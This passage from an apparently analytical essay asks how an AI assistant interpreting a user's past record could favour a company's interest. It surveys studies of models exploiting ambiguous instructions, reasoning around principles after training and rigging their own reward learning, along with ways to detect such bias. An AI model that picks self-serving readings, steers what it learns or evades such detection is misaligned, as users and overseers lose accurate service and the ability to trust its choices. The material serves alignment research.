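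Unlike the judges in those experiments, the models in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) had a stake in how they interpreted a request. In one experiment, a model's instructions were to comply with the user while keeping as many of its gold rings (or other objects) as possible. When the user asked for "some", Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked it separately what the user wanted, it always correctly answered more than one.

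A second experiment used rules of the form "if A and B or C", whose meaning depends on which two conditions are grouped together. Each rule determined how many points the model got in a card game, and every rule appeared twice, with the larger and smaller prizes swapped. A model that read a rule the same way both times would gain from one version and lose from the other, averaging 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that always picked the profitable reading would score 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity most, though it scored far below 100. In one case it worked out that it had earned 10 points, then noted that it had to get as many as possible, found a second reading and claimed 90.

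Swapping the prizes works like the test that would reveal capture in Ana's case, which keeps the record the same and changes only the company's product. The experiment shows that some models could already pick the reading that served a goal while knowing what the other party wanted. It doesn't show that they would acquire such a goal, because the researchers supplied it in the instructions. Several models hardly exploited the word "some", and all the models tested are now old.

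In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), Howe and Carroll trained a goal into Llama 3 8B using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs and not others. In one of five settings, they rewarded the model for recommending a quick payoff over a larger, later one. They then gave it principles that favored the larger, later payoff and told it to reason through them before answering.

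Over ten rounds of training, the model followed the principles less and less. It increasingly used motivated reasoning, in which someone starts from the conclusion they want and looks for arguments to support it. In one case the principles favoured the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff. It appealed to a principle about being helpful and played down the later reward because it "may not even need it in a year". A model trained to recommend safe options explained away principles that favoured risk, and a model trained to recommend risky options explained away principles that favoured safety.

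Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples and came within one point of the model's rating in 46. The motivated reasoning need not involve lying, because the written reasoning can accurately reflect a biased process. An assistant with an interest in robots might likewise reach 10H through reasoning that did not look dishonest.

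The principles in these experiments opposed the training, whereas Ana's record doesn't address the choice between the robot and the care home. If training can lead a model to argue its way around explicit principles, it seems plausible that training could sway a model even more easily where the record has a gap, but Howe and Carroll didn't test this. They ran each experiment once, on one small model, and rewarded only the unwanted behaviour. They doubt that a leading developer would train on data consisting only of such examples, and don't know whether a small share of them would have a similar effect.

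### A model of the uncompromised person

Wei Dai raised a related worry in 2021, in a discussion with Christiano about a future in which people's AI systems screen their messages for manipulation. Dai imagined an attacker whose AI talks with Christiano, perhaps for years, to convert him to some ideology. This might look to Christiano's AI like an ordinary exchange about ethics.

Dai considered a filter that would model what an "uncompromised" Dai might naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign that an AI had manipulated him. But people also change their minds for good reasons, so the filter would have to predict how an uncompromised Dai would change. If Dai reached an unexpected conclusion and wanted to discuss it with Christiano, his own AI might warn him that the message would look suspicious to Christiano's AI. Moral progress would then depend more on the filters' predictions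 than on what people thought. If the filters were wrong at the start, people might never be able to correct them together, because any proposal to change them could be part of an attack.

Interpreting Ana's record can have the same effect. An assistant that dismisses her objections relies on a model of what she would want if she had not been influenced, and whoever controls that model decides which of her changes of mind count as genuine.

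Christiano replied that the defence he had in mind would judge a message by its likely effects, not by whether its sender seemed compromised. He thought recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker generates many messages and sends the one most likely to work, an equally capable defender will form the same estimate of its effect. At first, the defender couldn't tell whether one such message was chance or manipulation. After a few, it would notice that the errors kept pushing towards the same conclusion, and would treat further messages of that kind as especially harmful.

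The reply also applies to readings. Suppose Ana's assistant has decided ten independent cases, each with two readings that were equally likely to be right, and every decision favoured the company. If the assistant were not selecting readings to favour the company, the chance of this would be $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Choosing among 1,024 combinations of readings gives the assistant a lot of power, but using all of it leaves a pattern that a defender can detect.

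An assistant that favours the company less often is harder to catch. Fair coin tosses would favour the company in at least eight of ten cases about 5.5% of the time, so that result is only weak evidence of bias. If the assistant kept favouring the company at the same rate for 100 cases, though, the count would be about 80, and the chance of getting at least that many by luck is less than one in a billion. The defender also has to allow for how many assistants it checks, since among 1,024 honest ones it should expect about one to favour the company in all ten cases by chance.

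### What the reply needs

To tell whether a run of decisions is suspicious, the defender must know how likely an honest assistant would be to produce it. If Ana really cared most about the house, an honest assistant would also favour it every time. And if ten decisions all follow from adopting 10H once, they count as a single coin toss, with a chance of 1 in 2 rather than 1 in 1,024. Christiano acknowledged that a defender might similarly see which of two messages pushes harder towards a conclusion without knowing whether the push is suspicious or reasonable, because only the attacker saw the messages it decided not to send. He thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the defender doesn't, or when the defender has to rely on other people's judgement.

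The defence also requires errors that the defender can recognize. Dai was thinking of false philosophical claims that neither Christiano nor his AI could identify as false. If Ana never had a preference between the house and the company, neither reading is an error. The defender could still notice that the assistant always resolved such cases in the company's favour, but only if it knew about the company's interest. Without a particular suspect, it could look at almost any series of decisions and find somebody who benefits.

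In a simplified version of the argument, Christiano supposed that a person's AI tries to estimate what the person would conclude after idealized deliberation. If the AI knows everything an attacker knows, it can allow for the attacker's influence on what the person says now, and the attacker can't shift the estimate in a direction it could predict. Christiano pointed out that nobody has defined the idealized process. Someone who defers to earlier preferences would need another standard for recognizing an error.

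The defender has to find out that the assistant made a choice at all. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave models conflicting instructions and checked whether their replies mentioned the conflict. Among replies that followed one side, only 0.14 to 2.92% flagged the conflict or hedged. The study tested open-weight Qwen and gpt-oss models on conflicting instructions, not on situations their instructions didn't cover. But if an assistant reports only its verdict, a defender has very few visible choices to count.

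The defender must not share the interpreter's bias either. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing a written constitution with models from different companies, because models of the same family share biases and their agreement doesn't show that the text is unambiguous. If Ana checked her assistant with a second copy of it, both might treat the robot as the natural choice.

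Finally, the defender needs enough cases before a serious one arrives, and someone must be able to act on what the defender finds. Appointments and groceries may provide hundreds of cases a year, but an assistant could decide all of those fairly and favour the company only once, when it chooses where Ana's mother will live.

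## Ways to limit the interpreter's freedom

Counting decisions can't protect Ana against a single biased one, so somebody has to limit the assistant's choices before it makes them.

### Acting only when the readings agree

The simplest precaution is for the assistant to act only if every reading leads to the same choice. If a new neighbour offered to take over the visits, 10F, 10H and 5F + 5H would all equal 10 for that arrangement, so the assistant could accept. But 10F and 10H rank the robot and the care home in opposite orders, so the assistant would have to stop and tell Ana.

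Carroll and colleagues propose a related rule for people whose preferences can change. They call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the AI's doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, and $EU_\theta$ is the total reward the person in cognitive state θ would expect. A policy can pass even if it influences the person, as long as no version of the person ends up worse off by their own standards. If several policies pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

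If an option must pass on every reading, often only inaction does. The natural Bob scores every exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, so the AI may never show him any. But the tired Diana can also veto every nudge that the energized Diana wants. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction passes by definition, so the rule would often recommend it in practice. Adding readings makes this worse. An action with an independent 90% chance of passing on each of ten readings has only a 35% chance of passing on all of them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, developers might reconsider whether to build the system at all.

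For Ana, the rule permits more than that. Suppose that if the assistant does nothing, her mother will go to an institution full of strangers, which scores 0 on all three readings. The robot and the care home both score at least 0 on every reading, so the assistant may choose either, but the rule gives no way to choose between them.

Now suppose that doing nothing would leave her mother alone in her own house. She would be at home without familiar company, so inaction would get the same scores as the robot. The robot still passes, but the care home fails, because on 10H it scores 0 and inaction scores 10. An assistant that favours the robot could therefore get that result by choosing how to describe inaction. It could also edit the list of readings. Somebody has to leave out the eccentric readings, because including them would rule out almost every option. If the assistant also left out 10F,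 the care home would not be better on any remaining reading.

Another cautious approach is to limit the AI's behaviour instead of its readings. The researcher Steven Byrnes suggested, as Armstrong and his collaborator Rebecca Gorman understood him, that an AI should learn to behave in ways that don't seem dangerous. They replied that an AI can bring about ordinary results by extraordinary means. For example, it might make an explanatory video that persuades someone to do something reasonable only because the colour scheme happens to hypnotize the viewer. Byrnes answered that they had a different implementation in mind, with an AI that tries to maximize the grades people give it. He agreed that such an AI might learn only to appear to follow norms.

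In Ana's case the assistant wouldn't need hypnosis, because recommending a care robot to a busy daughter looks normal, whatever led the assistant to adopt 10H.

### Asking Ana

Ana's mother needs somewhere to live, so the assistant can't put off acting for long. It could ask Ana instead, but it can't ask about everything. Armstrong gives the example of a robot that asks whether it may move six centimetres to the right. This question is usually pointless, but it's vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall.

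By now, Ana has also talked to the assistant every day for years, so her current answers can reflect the influence that the record was meant to exclude, even if someone else asks the questions.

The best time to ask Ana is while she is making the record, before the assistant has had any influence. One question could separate 10F from 10H. If each question halved the number of remaining readings, ten answers would pick out one of 1,024. But Ana would have to spend time answering questions that mostly concern situations that never arise. Someone also has to think of the readings before asking about them, which is hardest for the cases nobody foresees.

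### Rules for interpreting the rules

Ana could tell the assistant in advance how to interpret her, instead of answering questions about particular cases. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of preference that such instructions could express. Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone with racist instincts may wish they didn't have them. "Preference-change preferences" concern how preferences come about. A smoker might be glad to lose the taste for cigarettes through reflection, but object to losing it through subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues argue that the method matters even when the person approves of the result.

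Ana could use such instructions to make some of the choices that would otherwise be left to the assistant. She could ask it to imagine her as she was in the final year of the record, to use the best available estimate of any risk, and to do whatever makes her mother feel safest if the answer is still unclear. Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual conditions for an idealized preference, such as full information and plenty of time to think, are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. If Ana is one of them, she can say so, and the assistant needn't assume that her true preferences are the ones she has when calm.

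Unforeseen cases will test these rules too, as they tested Alice's "never manipulate me". Franklin and colleagues mention a definition that counts influence as manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice, but this still leaves it unclear whether soothing, truthful conversations are manipulative. They also say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so somebody has to judge how strong each one is. Ana could add a rule for judging strength, but somebody would have to interpret that rule too.

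This regress ends because people can apply a rule without first consulting another one. A gardener who is told to water the plants doesn't need a second instruction explaining the first, and usually waters the right ones. If every rule needed another to explain it, nobody could follow any instruction at all. The important question is how much is still in dispute when people stop consulting further rules and apply the one they have.

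Suppose each layer of rules leaves open a share $r$ of the cases it was meant to settle, counting any new disputes it creates. After $n$ layers, the share still open is $r^n$. If $r$ is 0.2, three layers leave 0.8% of the cases open. If $r$ is 1 or more, adding layers doesn't reduce the share of open cases.

He and colleagues have some evidence that $r$ can be small. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all interpreters give the same verdict, to 1, when they split evenly. In one experiment, they gave their panel of five models instructions adapted from legal canons, such as to read a rule narrowly. For the five most disputed rules, disagreement was generally highest, or close to it, without such an instruction. But not every instruction helped with every rule, and only a few helped with the rule about desiring nothing but humanity's benefit.

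In another experiment, He and colleagues had a model rewrite five vague rules. Average disagreement fell from about 0.34 to 0.04, which would make $r$ about 0.13. However, the interpreters were one model following 12 different strategies, and the test cases were ordinary chatbot conversations.

Greater agreement also doesn't mean the interpreters are following the author's intention. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty, while the rewritten version only forbade promoting or condoning them. A strict reader might say a soup recipe broke the original rule, since it does nothing to oppose torture, but it clearly complies with the new one. The rewrite removed this dispute by weakening the requirement. Most of the human reviewers found no substantial change of meaning in the chosen revisions, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't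 guarantee what the rulemaker intended.

The regress probably shrinks quickly for everyday requests. But nobody has measured it for cases unlike any considered by the people who wrote the rules, and the few cases left open may include the most serious ones. Ana could also end the regress by naming a person instead of adding another rule. If she says that her brother decides whenever her instructions don't settle something, the assistant still has to judge whether they do. But that question is narrower than what Ana would have wanted, and her brother can dispute the assistant's answer.

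### Learning a fact that the AI can't change

Another approach tries to remove the assistant's motive for choosing one reading over another by making the right reading a fact that the assistant can discover but can't affect. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AIs that act on their reward function while still learning it. In its example, a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor will ask one parent and accept the answer as final. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 if that is the right career, and being a doctor earns only 1. The effect of choosing which parent to ask depends on what the parents would say.

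| What the child expects | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | The child picks a career by picking a parent | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | The odds are even whomever the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career | Unriggable but influenceable |
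| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Either parent reveals the same answer | Uninfluenceable |

A learning process is riggable if the AI's behaviour can change the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities. It is uninfluenceable if what the AI learns depends only on facts about the world:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

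In this formula, $h$ is the full history of the AI's actions and observations, and $\mu$ is one possible world. $P(R \mid \mu)$ is the probability that $R$ is the right reward function in that world, and $P(\mu \mid h)$ is the probability that $\mu$ is the actual world, given the history. The AI's actions can affect how much it learns about the world, but not which reward function is right in each possible world.

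Riggable learning leads to strange behaviour. Suppose the child loses one point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available from being a doctor, even though asking her is the worse choice for either career. Armstrong and colleagues also ran a simulation in which both parents would have said doctor. The AI had this information and avoided asking them. As long as it hadn't asked, it counted each career as half right, so it went straight for the banker's money, for an expected score of 4.9. By the standard the parents would have given, it scored −0.1. Similarly, an assistant might avoid calling Ana's brother because it expects his answer to rule out the robot.

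It isn't enough for learning to be unriggable. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal is still 50% likely, so the AI hasn't rigged anything on average. But it will make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

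Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and explain the idea with an envelope. If people tell an AI to maximize the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, it can't affect what was written. If they tell it to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. They could instead tell it to maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the AI on. It could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from that about what would otherwise have been there.

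Deferring to earlier preferences resembles the first instruction, and the initial-reward objective relies on the same idea. But nothing in Ana's envelope covers care robots, so to decide about them the assistant needs something like the third instruction, which is to work out what she would have written.

To apply the method, designers choose a default policy, and the right reward function is the one the AI would have learned by following it. In the simulation, the default was to go straight to the mother, so the right career was the one she would name. When both parents would have said doctor, an AI built this way went directly to the doctor's square and scored 0.9. When the parents disagreed, a default of going to the father would have made the opposite career the right one. The designers can therefore still influence the result, even though the AI can't. For example, a company that sells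 robots could choose the default from which its assistant learns about Ana.

The method also does not make the answer correct. An assistant that chose between 10H and 10F using the result of a coin toss from last year would have an uninfluenceable learning process. To do better than chance, it needs an accurate model of what Ana would have written.

A drawback of this method is that the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, because Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. That requirement conflicts with asking Ana later, since an assistant that learns from her corrections has an incentive to influence them. Even in the parents example, someone would have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, which Armstrong and colleagues leave to others.

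### Comparing with a world without the AI

Preferences that develop without the AI would also be free of its influence. One of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that moment if the AI had done nothing:

$$\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This "natural shifts" objective can avoid lock-in, because if Bob would have given up conspiracy theories within a year on his own, the AI stops scoring them highly after a year. However, under this objective the AI no longer helps anyone change for the better. The objective also doesn't prevent all harmful influence. Derek would go on dreaming of being a poet if left alone, so the AI still has a reason to push him into a life he will hate.

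Using this objective requires estimating how people would have changed without the AI. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on records of what recommenders had shown users and what the users had chosen, then used it to predict how preferences would develop under a different recommender. Ideally, "natural" change would be what happens to someone who can see and consider all the available content. As a practical substitute, they used a recommender that picks content at random.

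They then compared a recommender trained only for long-term engagement with one also trained to show content that users would have valued under their initial and "natural" preferences. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The value of what users chose rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when measured by their initial preferences, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when measured by their "natural" preferences. Training on these measures was bound to improve them, so the result mainly shows how much the protection reduces engagement. It also depends on a simulated world in which manipulation increases engagement and the researchers know the users' true preferences. When they relied on their learned model instead, its scores for the manipulative recommender were too high, though still lower than for the other one.

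Kanwal and Tran use a baseline to limit influence instead of scoring actions. They compare the average preferences expected under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those expected under a reference policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between the two. This distance may never exceed a limit $\delta_{\max}$, and its sum over all steps may not exceed a budget $B$. Suppose Ana would have given familiar company a weight of 5 without the assistant, and the limit is 1. The assistant could shift that weight by 0.1 a month, but it would have to stop after ten months. A constant gap of 0.5 would use up a budget of 20 in 40 months.

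Because the formula compares averages, it would allow an assistant to push Ana all the way to 10F or all the way to 10H with equal probability, since her expected weight would stay at 5. More importantly, the limit covers only changes to the present Ana. An assistant could leave her exactly as she would have been and still choose 10H when it interprets her record. Bounded influence helps with interpretation indirectly, by making Ana's own account of what she meant more trustworthy.

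A baseline can also reveal when an assistant influences which cases arise. Suppose that without an assistant, Ana would have organized the visits herself and found a new neighbour when the old one moved away. Her mother would still be at home among familiar people, which scores 10 on every reading. Compared with this baseline, the robot is worse on 10F and the care home is worse on 10H. If the comparison started only after the visits stopped, the assistant would not be penalized for failing to look for a new neighbour.

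But nobody observes what Ana's life would have been like without the assistant. As with the question of what she would have said, somebody must choose the assumptions, such as whether she would have had no help, a different AI or a human adviser. Kanwal and Tran say that the choice depends on the context. For education, they suggest comparing an AI with a human tutor. They add that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable where people's preferences already reflect something harmful, such as addiction.

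Experiments can answer part of the question. Kanwal and Tran cite a study in which researchers randomly cut off some people's access to Facebook before the 2018 US election, which reduced their political polarization and improved their reported well-being. Such a study measures the average effect on a group, but not what any one member would otherwise have wanted. It will also be harder to run if nearly everyone relies on AI, because a person who gives up their own assistant will still talk to people who have one.

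### Separate interpreters

Ana could have someone else interpret her record instead of trying to make one assistant trustworthy. If the company that sells robots supplies her assistant, a separate interpreter could decide between 10F and 10H without knowing what the company sells. This would cost money and take time, and another party would see years of private messages about her family.

Courts have further safeguards, and He and colleagues argue that AI training lacks comparable ones. Judges have to respect earlier rulings, and higher courts can review their interpretations of a law. If an assistant were bound by its own earlier readings, the first one would matter more, so someone should check it with particular care. Legislatures also leave records of why they passed a law, while the people who write principles for AI usually don't record their reasons. If the interpreter had to publish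 its reasons, Ana's brother could see that it had chosen between two readings and question the choice.

Review also has limits. If a reviewer finds after a year that the interpreter favoured the robot, Ana's mother will already have spent that year with it. And if reviewers' decisions affect what the assistant learns, it has a reason to influence the reviewers.

A panel of interpreters seems to offer better protection than a single one, since several would have to make the same mistake. The size of the benefit depends on how often they are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two interpreters both accept the same false claim as

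$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their individual error rates on false claims, and $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.2 the figure is about 7%, and with a correlation of 0.77 it is about 16%, hardly better than using one interpreter.

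Correlations this high do occur. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models gave about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

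Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by training simple classifiers to judge from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates also mattered, and these varied widely from pair to pair.

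Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, each must have made a mistake. Someone could similarly ask each interpreter whether Ana cared more about the house than the company, and then whether she cared more about the company than the house. Answering yes to both would show that the interpreter was agreeing with the question instead of relying on the record. However, an interpreter that consistently answers "the house" passes the test whether or not it is right, so the check catches almost no errors in models that rarely contradict themselves.

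All these studies used questions with correct answers. When Ana's record leaves a question open, the models on a panel may agree only because they share a default, like the preference for broad readings that He and colleagues found. Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement, because it means the record probably leaves the question open. Adding people to the panel should make a shared default easier to notice. Relatives tend to project their own wishes, but Ana's brother and her mother's doctor are unlikely to have the same biases as the models or each other.

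The table shows how far each remedy restricts the four routes to capture.

| Remedy | Choosing the reading | Choosing facts and descriptions | Steering which cases arise | Unintended bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back or asking | Restricts it if someone else lists the readings | Restricts it only if disputed facts also trigger a question | Does not restrict it | Can reveal it if the person's answers are still independent |
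| Rules set in advance | Leaves fewer readings | Fixes the settings that the person specified | Restricts it only if a rule covers it | Leaves it in how the AI applies the rules |
| Uninfluenceable learning | Removes the incentive to steer what the AI learns | Removes the incentive to choose whom to ask for the answer they will give | Does not restrict it | Leaves errors in the model of the person |
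| Comparison with a world without the AI | Does not restrict it | Does not restrict it | Can expose it if the comparison starts early enough | Can reveal influence on groups of people |
| Separate interpreters | Restricts it unless they share a bias | Restricts it if they gather their own facts | Restricts it only if they examine how the case arose | Reveals only biases they do not share |
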